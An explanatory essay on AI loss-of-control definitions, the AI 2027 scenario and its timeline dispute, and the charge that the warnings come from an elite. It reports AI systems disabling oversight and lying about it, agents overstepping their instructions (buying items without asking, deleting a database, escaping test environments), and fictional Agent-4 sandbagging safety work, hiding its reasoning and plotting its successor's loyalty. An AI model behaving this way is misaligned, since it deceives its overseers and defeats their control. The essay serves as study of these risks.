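# AI loss-of-control scenarios and the objection that they ignore how ordinary people adapt

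## What loss of control means and what the objection claims

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems that matter to them, either temporarily or permanently. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised versions of this worry in the early decades of computing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 review of the scientific evidence, some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others do not, because they expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

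A different reply, the elite objection, comes from outside that technical dispute. The objection is that the warnings come from an elite that is far from everyday life and underrates adaptation, the changes in work, habits, rules and institutions by which people absorb a new technology. Whether it succeeds depends partly on what the warnings are about, and published definitions of loss of control differ more than one might expect.

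### Misalignment, agents and superintelligence

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its makers or users intend, which can happen without malice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a game-playing system to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old spot.

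An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools, such as a web browser or a payment form, to carry out tasks over many steps. An agent that misreads a request can make a mistaken purchase or delete a file, whereas a chatbot would only give a bad answer.

Some researchers write as if loss of control required superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Others set a lower threshold. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) notes that the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

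### Where the definitions part

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition, from January 2025, used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control" instead. Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research pointed out that the older phrase did not make clear whether an event counted if people could recover, but only at enormous expense. The new definition includes such events.

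The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) defines loss of control differently, as covering risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", a definition reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025). The Code gives makers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, as the chairs of its safety chapter explain in *AI Act Documents*. Under that chapter, providers must always assess the risk of loss of control, along with risks concerning weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

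That definition sets no minimum level of harm and applies whether or not people can recover. Read literally, it covers events that have already happened. Stix and colleagues cite a coding system that wiped a production database after its users had told it to change nothing. They argue against this reading because the Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk and requires systemic risks to have a significant impact on the EU market. Their argument seems sound, but it relies on the surrounding text, not on the definition itself.

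They propose grading events by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has started), which gives three degrees of loss of control.

*Deviation* covers small harms that people can easily stop. For example, a user asked OpenAI's agent Operator only to find the cheapest option, but it bought that option without asking. Stix and colleagues do not count such events as loss of control proper.

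*Bounded loss of control* covers great damage that people can contain, though with difficulty and perhaps heavy losses. In a scenario from Kalra and Boudreaux (2025), an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and work at hospitals and ports slows drastically. People take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. Most people would probably experience this as a cancelled surgery or empty shop shelves.

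*Strict loss of control* is permanent and total, and the main case is human extinction. It has no real everyday example, but the closest would be the same hospital closing and never reopening, there or anywhere else.

The table applies the definitions to four kinds of event. The verdicts on the Code follow its literal wording.

| Event | EU Code | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Playbook |
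|---|---|---|---|
| A shopping agent buys something without asking | Counts | Does not count | Deviation only |
| An AI system locks staff out of the computers that hospitals and ports run on | Counts | Counts if regaining control is extremely costly | Bounded |
| Humanity dies out after AI systems escape control | Counts | Counts | Strict |
| People come to rely on AI for decisions and stop overseeing it | Unclear | Outside the main definition | Out of scope |

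Stix and colleagues based their scale on a review of 130 works. They found 40 loss-of-control scenarios and judged only 12 concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Eight of the 12 were bounded and four ended in extinction. The damage in all 12 was well above roughly $1.4 billion, the line they drew between deviation and loss of control by adjusting a US government threshold for national-level events. Most of the scenarios that researchers describe in detail are therefore disasters that people survive and eventually contain, and critics or supporters who treat "loss of control" as another name for extinction overlook them.

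Stix and colleagues had no separate measure of persistence and used the same dollar estimate for it as for severity. Their chart therefore cannot show an event that is severe but quickly contained. This weakness matters for the elite objection because a society that adapts well should interrupt the harm sooner, and the chart offers no independent evidence on how well people would cope.

### How control goes, and how fast

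Loss of control can be sudden, when AI systems outmanoeuvre people within a short time, or gradual. Barrett and colleagues report the same contrast under the names "decisive", for a quick, overt takeover, and "accumulative", for a build-up of threats and vulnerabilities until some trigger point. *AI 2027* is a well-known scenario of the sudden kind. In the gradual disempowerment argument, people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture, without any AI plotting it. The Institute for Security and Technology judges gradual emergence more likely in its *AI Loss of Control Risk*.

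Loss of control is active when an AI system undermines its overseers, for instance by disabling a monitor or concealing its actions. Researchers have produced simple versions of this in laboratories. When they told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats these results as early signs, but concludes that the systems of early 2026 could not yet bring about a loss of control.

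In passive loss of control, people stop exercising meaningful oversight even though the system does not resist it. They stop because the system is convenient or because they can no longer do the work themselves. The same report cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. This is far less serious than losing control of a hospital, but it shows how people can gradually lose the ability to do without a system while everything appears to work.

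Sudden loss of control is often active and gradual loss of control is often passive, but there are exceptions. An AI system might work against its overseers slowly, by persuading users over months to grant it wider permissions. Dependence that took years to build could also lead to a sudden crisis if a service that thousands of firms relied on failed.

The difference matters because the two kinds of loss need different remedies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions that must occur together for active loss: an AI system with sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Deployment is largely a human choice, since whoever installs a system decides what it can access. A customer-service chatbot has far fewer opportunities to cause harm than a system with access to cloud computing. A hospital can deny an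 agent permission to alter patient records, but the slow loss of its own staff's skills is harder to prevent because each step looks like a gain in efficiency.

### Control of what?

All these definitions concern control over AI systems. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that this focus misses what people care about. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they exclude goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising. They say control requires four things. A person or group must be able to choose and revise goals. They need a working loop of noticing, deciding and acting, and enough capacity to deal with obstacles. The parts of an organisation must also work towards roughly the same goals.

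On this account, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and have long done so. One case that Chin and colleagues collect is the payments company Klarna, which slowed its hiring after an AI assistant took on what Klarna called the work of 700 customer-service agents. Service got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive conceded that cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire. In the Netherlands, a system for flagging welfare applicants, which like Klarna's assistant was nowhere near superintelligent, contributed to false fraud accusations against thousands of families.

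Whether control has been lost depends on whose control is meant and at what level. When a delivery driver skids off the road, the driver loses control of the truck, but the company can send another. If an earthquake stops most of its drivers, the company can no longer make its deliveries. Chin and colleagues conclude that people do not need control at every level, as long as failures at lower levels do not undermine the most important goals, such as a reliable supply of food.

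The definition is so broad that a comatose patient and a broken thermostat both qualify, which partly explains the finding that loss of control is commonplace. That finding is little evidence of whether a catastrophe is likely. Stix and colleagues worry that stretching the term this way could lead to "crying wolf" and feed scepticism about the serious cases. Still, asking what people need to keep control of is useful when considering the elite objection, because we can answer that question only by looking at ordinary lives. Klarna could reverse course because there were still people to hire. Much of the argument about adaptation is about whether that will remain true as AI spreads.

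### The objection taken apart

The elite objection conflates three claims, one about the speakers, one about adaptation and one about power. Each requires different evidence and, if true, would weaken the warnings differently.

Part of the objection is that the people who warn about loss of control are an elite removed from ordinary life. Researchers can test this claim with biographies and surveys. Even if it were entirely correct, the warnings could still be true. Judging a claim false because of where it came from or why someone believes it is the genetic fallacy. The claim about elites still has some force, because people rely on expert judgement when evidence is thin. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the evidence is still insufficient to determine whether today's capabilities would scale to loss of control. If the experts share a blind spot, that is a reason to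 give their judgement less weight, but not to dismiss an experiment or argument that others can check.

Of the three claims, only the one about adaptation bears directly on whether the catastrophe would happen. It has two parts, which critics tend to treat as one: that the scenarios leave adaptation out, and that adaptation would prevent the catastrophe. Reading the scenarios is enough to settle the first. The second is about the world and does not follow from the first, since a story about a fire may leave out the fire brigade even though no brigade could have arrived in time. Whether adaptation would prevent the catastrophe also depends on the kind of loss. In a bounded loss of control, people can adapt before, during or after the event, and resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, may make a large difference. In a strict loss of control, recovery is impossible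 by definition, so adaptation has to work beforehand. If the danger is dependence, adaptation may be how people become dependent.

The claim about power is that talk of losing control gives authority to a few, whether AI companies or the governments that would supervise them. Chin and colleagues offer some support for this, citing an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supplied 88% of the language-model services that businesses bought through programming interfaces in 2025. They also describe how a government can use AI to strengthen its own control at the people's expense. But they deny that one group's loss of control is always another's gain, because everyone can lose control at once. Loss of control can be a real danger even if companies or governments also use it as a pretext for taking more authority.

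Each claim could be true while the other two were false. The critics would be right only about who is worried if the alarm came solely from wealthy technologists, but an AI system could spread faster than anyone could respond and the proposed remedy was a modest limit on permissions that any local inspector could enforce. They would be right only about adaptation if nurses and warehouse workers raised the alarm, hospitals and firms had ample time to restrict the systems, and no one gained authority from the warnings. They would be right only about power if the same workers raised the alarm and society could not cope, but lawmakers responded by reserving advanced AI for three licensed companies.

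The claims can even conflict. People can adapt only if they are free to refuse a system, change a rule or go back to an older way of working. If authority over AI passes to a few companies and officials, ordinary people will have less of that freedom, and the prediction that they would adapt in time becomes harder to defend.

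## AI 2027, a scenario of sudden loss of control

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is a month-by-month story about an American company that uses AI to speed up its AI research and loses control of the resulting systems. In one ending, an AI system wipes out humanity in 2030. In the other, a very small group of people stays in control.

Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, Eli Lifland is a top-ranked competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen has done AI safety research, and Romeo Dean was finishing a degree at Harvard. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain on the scenario's website that the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material in a livelier style. The elite objection's description of who is speaking fits this group fairly well.

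They wrote the story by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they started over many times. They wrote the deadly ending first and later added the hopeful one, which starts from roughly the same premises. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. He said a vaguer forecast is more likely to be true, but a detailed one offers specific hypotheses. One wrong date therefore does little to discredit the scenario, and its vivid detail isn't evidence that it will happen.

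### From automated coding to automated research

The story's main company is the fictional OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. OpenBrain focuses on building AI systems that are good at AI research, expecting each one to help build the next. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure how much AI speeds up this research with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

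| Date in the story | System | Multiplier | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Solves well-specified coding problems, fails at simple long tasks |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Almost as good as the top human research engineers |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Codes better than any human |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, better organised | 10 | Leaves most of the human staff with nothing useful to add |
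| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Each copy does AI research better than any human |

The research multipliers are lower than a reader might expect from the number of AI workers. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which Kokotajlo and colleagues equate to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Research on algorithms becomes only four times faster, because someone has to choose the right experiments and the experiments take time to run. Better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which AI labour does not speed up, so the overall pace of progress roughly doubles. By September the copies of Agent-4 make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

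All of this happens inside one company, so the slow spread of technology through ordinary firms and public offices would hardly delay it. That slow spread is the main reason to expect society to have time to adapt.

### How the successors go wrong

OpenBrain has a written list of goals and rules for its systems, called the Spec, but it cannot check whether training has made a system follow the Spec for the right reasons. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe one way training could fail to do this.

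Training on huge amounts of text first teaches a system to imitate any kind of author. Further training gives it a single character, that of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and in the story this works. The company then trains the system to complete long and difficult tasks. The graders can recognise a false claim about a well-defined technical problem, but on less clear-cut questions they cannot tell an honest answer from one that only looks honest, so they reward both.

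Over time this distorts the system's character. It loosens its idea of honesty until it no longer counts convenient phrasing as lying. It also starts to pursue things like information and resources for their own sake, rather than as means to other goals. At first the system works out each time how more resources would help it be a good assistant, but that reasoning uses computation, so training gradually removes it and leaves the pursuit of resources in place.

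In AI 2027, Agent-2 is still mostly aligned, Agent-3 is misaligned but does not work against the company, and Agent-4 knowingly works against it. Kokotajlo and colleagues present this as one specific hypothesis in a field without a consensus, and they think it quite plausible that a system like Agent-4 would care about people to some extent. The danger depends on what the system does, whether or not it has an inner life, and they tell readers who dislike describing AI in mental terms to read "understands" as "behaves as if it understands".

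In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the strongest case that a trained system's goals will differ from the intended ones. They argue that engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, without writing in its goals, and that many different sets of goals could produce the same good scores. They compare this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, which left people with a taste for sweetness. Once people had the technology, they invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy, which would have been hard to predict from knowing only what selection had favoured. Similarly, a system could behave well throughout training and then pursue something nobody wanted once it became powerful enough to have new options. Yudkowsky and Soares expect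 everyone to die if a superintelligence is built with anything like present methods.

The analogy with evolution is better evidence that goals can diverge than that they almost certainly will, let alone by enough to kill everyone. Developers can inspect a model, pause training to run tests and go back to an earlier version, none of which evolution could do. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that these checks must work before a system is strong enough to defeat them, and that nobody gets a second attempt afterwards. That is a serious answer, but it depends on how suddenly systems become that strong. In *AI 2027* the developers do have time to go back to an earlier version, and the hopeful ending depends on it.

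### Concealment

From Agent-3 onwards, OpenBrain's systems stop writing out their reasoning in English. Instead, they pass long strings of numbers back to themselves, which people cannot read. Each string can carry over a thousand times as much information as a word-sized unit of text, which carries about 16.6 bits. Much of the plot depends on this change. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that if the first systems to automate AI research still reason mostly in readable and faithful English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and their story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

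Agent-4 does not try to escape, because OpenBrain will let it design its successor, Agent-5, as long as it appears loyal. It plans to make Agent-5 serve Agent-4 instead of the Spec, and it deliberately does poor work on the small share of safety research that might expose it.

OpenBrain more or less catches Agent-4. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety tasks, as if they had been doing them badly on purpose. Probes that look for internal signs of deception also go off often, but they are prone to false alarms. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that a real company would catch nothing.

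### The vote and the two endings

OpenBrain's safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3, but OpenBrain's leaders fear this would hand the lead to China, where DeepCent is two months behind. In October 2027 an insider leaks a memo from the safety team to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee the project. The committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

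In the race ending, the oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. A few quick fixes make the warning signs go away. By November Agent-5 is working inside the company, and within weeks it is advising the most powerful people in Washington. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that December 2027 is probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future, though hardly anyone notices. The economy booms, cures arrive weekly, and in 2029 the United States and China sign a treaty that replaces both countries' AI systems with a common successor. The treaty is a sham arranged by the two systems, both of which are misaligned. In mid-2030 the successor releases biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

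This is a strict loss of control on the scale that Stix and colleagues propose. It is also sudden, since Agent-4 appears only three months before the point of no return. But the deaths come about two and a half years after the loss of control, and in that time most people's lives become more comfortable.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down instead. OpenBrain cuts the copies of Agent-4 off from their shared memory, so they have to communicate in English. It brings in several dozen outside experts, who question isolated copies. The copies can't agree on a story and contradict one another. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which reasons in readable English but is weaker as a result, with a multiplier of 20 compared with Agent-4's 70. Its successor, Safer-2, is aligned, and by April 2028 OpenBrain has a superintelligence that does what its overseers want.

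In the race ending, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, so the decision that saves humanity delays it by only four months. Such a short delay makes the slowdown look easier than it would probably be. Kokotajlo and colleagues prefer slowing down to racing, but they reject many of the other choices in the slowdown branch and do not offer it as a plan. One clear reason is that it ends with a tiny group of people controlling the AI systems on which everyone else depends. Critics who say that talk of losing control gives authority to a few people fear exactly this outcome.

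### The argument beneath the story

Without the characters and dates, the race ending rests on six premises.

1. AI systems will soon do the work of the best programmers at AI companies, faster and more cheaply. (Empirical. Forecasters can extend measured trends, although they disagree about how.)
2. Automating first the coding and then the research will make AI progress many times faster, even though computing power remains limited. (Empirical. Nobody has observed anything like it on this scale.)
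3. Training that rewards what looks good to graders can produce a system with goals that its makers did not intend. (The possibility is conceptual, because two systems with different goals can earn the same scores. How often it happens, and how far the goals stray, is empirical.)
4. A capable system with such goals will have reason to hide them and to seek influence. (Conceptual, since influence helps with almost any goal. Whether real systems act on that reason is empirical.)
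5. The people in charge will not find clear proof in time, and they will not stop on weaker evidence while a rival is close behind. (Empirical, and mostly a claim about companies and governments.)
6. Once the system has enough influence, nobody can take control back. (Partly conceptual, because a system that is better than people at everything would also be better at keeping power. How much influence is enough, and how quickly a system could gain it, is empirical.)

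*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that in any argument that ends in extinction, evidence for one premise is not evidence for the next, so the first failure, its spread, the failure of safeguards and the loss of any chance to recover each need a separate explanation. For example, a laboratory test in which a model disables its monitor supports the claim about hiding and seeking influence, but it is not evidence of whether a committee would ignore the result.

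It is also easy to overestimate the probability of a long chain of premises. If each of the six premises had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six were true would be about 26%. These percentages are illustrative, and the calculation covers only this one route to disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki add that one can infer little about the total risk from blocking one route until someone has examined the others.

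The elite objection applies mainly to the last two premises, that people will fail to stop and that they will be unable to recover. It gives no reason to doubt that AI will automate research or that training can produce the wrong goals.

### What ordinary people do

*AI 2027* depicts ordinary people adapting to AI throughout the scenario. In 2025 most people refuse to let an AI agent buy things without asking, but over the next few years they get used to small automatic purchases as the agents become more reliable. In late 2026 the market for junior programmers is in turmoil, while people who can manage teams of AI systems earn a great deal. Ten thousand people march against AI in Washington. By July 2027 one American in ten considers an AI system a close friend, but 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain and only 25% approve. The government responds to the anger with job training and unemployment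 insurance.

After the leak in October, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. Congress issues subpoenas, and many legislators want to stop AI altogether. In the race ending, most of the public supports negotiating a pause with China, but the President continues AI development.

The claim that the scenario leaves out adaptation is therefore wrong about people, but closer to the truth about institutions. Trade unions, insurers, local governments and professional bodies have almost no part in the story, and Kokotajlo and colleagues dismiss Congress and the courts in a footnote as too slow, too divided, too deferential to the President or too poorly informed. That may be a fair guess about a crisis that lasts a few months, but they give it only a sentence or two, while they spend pages on how China steals a model.

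There are three points at which people's responses might change the outcome.

The earliest is January 2027, when OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2. Only about 200 of the company's staff, some 50 officials and a number of Chinese spies know everything it can do. People cannot adapt to a system they have never heard of. If a law had required OpenBrain to disclose the systems it used internally, the argument that breaks out in October could have started nine months earlier, over a much weaker system.

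The committee's vote in October is the most obvious point where the public could change the outcome. Humanity goes extinct unless two members change sides, which they do in the slowdown ending partly because of "immense public pressure". But the same leak and backlash precede the vote in both endings, and AI 2027 never explains why public anger sways the committee in only one. The endings split there because the story needed a place to branch. Protest and public opinion can therefore save everyone in the scenario, but the story gives no way to judge how likely that is.

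The last chance to resist comes in 2028, after the supposed point of no return. Agent-5 still needs people to build its factories, and workers pour into the new industrial zones for very high wages. A mass refusal to work there would at least slow it down, but in the story nobody has a reason to refuse. Politicians whom Agent-5 advises are generous to people who lose their jobs, and those people are happy to be replaced. Earlier warnings about AI have not come true, so the remaining sceptics sound like cranks. People have concluded from experience that the systems are safe. Relying on experience is normally sensible, but in this scenario it leads them to lose control.

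Elections hardly help in the scenario. The next presidential election is in November 2028, eleven months after the last month in which control was still possible. The slowdown ending includes a real campaign, in which every candidate promises support for people who lose their jobs. But before the vote, the government releases a superhuman system that it has secretly instructed to improve the public's view of AI.

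Critics who trust ordinary people's good sense therefore need to say when it would affect the outcome. In *AI 2027*, the public is rightly suspicious of AI long before the government is, but it lacks information and a way to make the committee listen.

### The dispute over the dates

Adaptation takes time, so it matters a great deal whether the scenario's dates are sound. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, is the most detailed criticism of those dates. It covers only the forecast of when a superhuman coder will arrive, which the scenario places in March 2027, and does not address the arguments about misalignment.

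That forecast relies partly on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates a system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. The forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and a doubling time of 4.5 months. They gave roughly 40% probability to the doubling time staying constant and about as much to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (4.5 months, then about 4.1, then about 3.6).

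The problem is that those shrinking intervals add up to a finite total. The time needed for *n* doublings is 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months, which never exceeds 45 months, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon within four years. The starting horizon doesn't affect the date. As titotal points out, a system that began with a horizon of a nanosecond would become infinitely capable on the same date. When a Reddit user lowered the starting horizon in the full simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median arrival date was 2035, and the most likely date was still in 2026.

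A curve like that needs strong support, and titotal found little. When run backwards, the model implied that AI had sped up research since 2022 by far more than one of the forecasters believed. With only 11 data points, very different curves fitted the record about equally well. Two faster-than-exponential curves were almost indistinguishable up to 2025, but by 2030 one had become infinite while the other gave a horizon of a few months. Lifland confirmed that a graph the authors had shared as the scenario's prediction did not come from their model.

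The forecasters conceded a good deal in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and attributed their model's poor fit with the past largely to a bug in their code. Correcting the errors titotal directly identified made the median date for a superhuman coder about nine months later. After they also addressed another critic's points and made a few fixes of their own, the median under Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

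They kept the superexponential curve. By their definition, an AI system that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, and it can only reach that in finite time if the doublings speed up. They also argue that going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks depends more on general skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks does. They expect the doublings to come faster as the horizon grows because long tasks have more of these skills in common than short ones do. They now think they gave the curve too little weight. titotal had already objected that a year-long software project requires years of experience, and that AI systems have far fewer examples of such projects to learn from. Neither side has measurements that settle this. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer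 on AI, welcomed the criticism but thought that titotal in several places demanded too close a match with past data.

titotal was right about the arithmetic, and a forecast that moves by more than two years after a round of corrections should not be trusted much to the nearest month. The forecasters were never confident of the date. AI 2027 says that events in 2027 could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster, and the forecasters compare their work to a war game, which can prepare people for a conflict without predicting its course. They have also said that their newer model gives longer timelines overall than the original.

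Neither side of this dispute discusses how two extra years would affect the elite objection. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that if superhuman coders arrive later, the steps after them will probably take longer too, since slow early progress suggests that the remaining problems are also harder. People would then have more time both before and during the crisis. In the story, a month passes between Agent-4's arrival and the leak, and the committee votes soon afterwards. If those weeks became a year, Congress could finish its hearings and voters might get a say before the committee decided. The extra time would not help if the company kept its systems secret throughout.

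## The public warnings of 2023 and 2026 and the charge of elitism

AI researchers and company leaders have warned openly of human extinction for years, whereas in *AI 2027* the public learns of the danger from a leaked memo. Two of the real warnings reached far beyond the field: a one-sentence statement in May 2023 and a researcher's resignation in September 2026 from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Critics on the left and the right have responded by focusing on the kind of people who issue such warnings.

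### What the warners claimed and asked for

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the Statement on AI Risk on 30 May 2023. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 100 AI professors signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Signatories with no obvious stake in AI included the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

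The statement is a single sentence and contains no reasons, dates or proposals. Its organisers wanted to make it easier to speak about extreme risks, and people with very different views could sign such a short text. But nobody could tell from it what the signatories wanted governments to do.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, was almost unknown when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge quantities of text, images and code. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Two days later his post had more than 150 million views, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026).

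In his best-known sentence, Coxon said that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. This is a claim about his colleagues' beliefs, and some of them soon confirmed it. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was correct. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

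The figure was Hubinger's personal estimate, not a company forecast, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out. The estimate also covers a longer period than Coxon's warning. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* reports that Hubinger considers today's models low risk.

Samuel Marks, another safety researcher at Anthropic, argued in more detail. Writing in a personal capacity, he said that developers cannot program an AI system to behave as they would like. They have methods that nudge it towards better behaviour, but none that works robustly. Systems from several companies had recently hacked their way out of test environments and into real firms without being asked to. He wrote that the plan, insofar as there is one, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training to align their successors.

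Coxon asked for much more than the signatories of 2023 had. In a long extract of his thread, printed in Croatian in Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, he said that nobody should launch such a gamble from a private company's Slack channel. He thought that American companies could now agree to slow down together, and that preventing a global race might take costly measures, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. He also urged researchers at AI companies to demand different conditions before going further.

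Neither warning included much that ordinary people could do. Forlini, a technology reporter, writes that a friend who covers the arts asked her what to do about the coming apocalypse, and that Coxon's post had no answer.

### Critics who blame the experts

Days after the 2023 statement, Norman Lewis argued in *The problem with AI apocalypticism* that the warnings express an elite's low opinion of people. Lewis, managing director of a firm called Futures Diagnosis and a visiting fellow at the think tank MCC Brussels, says the warners assume technology alone determines how society develops. He replies that technologies have changed society only because people adopted them and adapted them to their needs. He thinks the warners overlook this because they have stopped believing in human agency, and so to them "machines are agents, while humans are passive objects". Their fear, he argues, then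 produces laws that hold the technology back, which makes the fear look justified.

This is almost purely the charge of elitism, but its point about adoption is a real argument. The argument works well for technologies that people can decline to buy, but less well for a system that a company uses internally to build the next one, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, because that use doesn't depend on customers adopting the system.

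Lewis's description of the warners is also inaccurate in one respect. People who call for a slowdown, or for a risk to be a global priority, must think that humans can still change the outcome. But they mostly have researchers, executives and governments in mind, so Lewis would have been closer to the truth if he had said that the warners leave *ordinary* people out.

Toby Young, a journalist and Conservative peer, calls the warnings an "elite boondoggle" in The Spectator's *AI Armageddon has replaced climate change hysteria* (May 2026). He argues that prophecy turns obscure technologists into public intellectuals, and that educated liberals welcome it because the remedy is more committees, institutes and board seats for people like them. He sees no need for more regulation because he thinks a rogue chatbot that escaped from a company's laboratory would destroy the company's business. By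 July 2026, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, without putting OpenAI out of business.

Shyam Sankar is chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to governments and companies. He called the belief that AI will end humanity a "doomsday cult" in an interview reported with approval by the conservative website Townhall (2026). He blamed effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its money and attention into AI risk. Sankar said its followers want to create a "machine god" and that Americans should instead use AI to create jobs and prosperity.

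In *The death of humanity* (2026), Stephen Messer, co-founder of Collective[i], which sells AI software to sales teams, argues that most people who call AI dangerous "need it to be dangerous" because this makes them important. He says they spent the decade up to 2023 predicting mass unemployment, then switched to predicting extinction when the jobs did not disappear. As evidence, he cites an American unemployment rate of around 4.3 to 4.5% and a study in which Anthropic's own economists found no detectable rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI.

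Those figures are a fair reply to people who predicted that the jobs would be gone by now, but they have no bearing on extinction. Messer is also wrong to date the switch to late 2023. The one-sentence statement came out in May of that year, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Sankar, who is on Messer's side, complains that the cult has been predicting the end since the early 2000s.

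### Critics who blame the owners

Other critics think the danger lies in who owns the technology. Kenan Malik's essay *Fear of Democracy as Fear of Technology* (2024), first published in the *Observer*, discusses H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic war leads to an unelected world government. The novel's King Egbert remarks that the governed will consent by keeping silent. Wells thought the common man "a violent fool in social and public affairs". Malik uses the term "Egbert manoeuvre" for the claim that a technology is so dangerous that a select few must control it, beyond democratic pressure.

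His example is OpenAI, whose founders promised to benefit humanity as a whole. When the company kept the workings of its models secret, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever said this would stop malicious people from misusing them. Emails that OpenAI later released show that Sutskever had told Elon Musk years earlier that the company should become less open as AI developed, and that Musk had agreed. They had therefore planned the secrecy early, rather than in response to some new danger. This doesn't make the danger a pretext, because someone who expected dangerous AI from the start would also have planned for secrecy.

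Malik's charge applies more to a company that hides its models than to Coxon, who objected to a private company making this decision at all. But someone would have to enforce a ban on more capable models, and Coxon says little about who would hold the enforcers to account.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) published *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* in response to the 2023 statement on the day it appeared. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, Jeremy Howard works at the AI group fast.ai and Arvind Narayanan studies AI's effects on society. They accept that a future AI system might go rogue, but argue that people using AI recklessly or maliciously could cause the same harms much earlier, and that technology's greatest dangers have come from the people who control it. They also argue that the industry leaders who signed were best placed to gain power from AI, and that the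 regulations those leaders proposed would give them still more.

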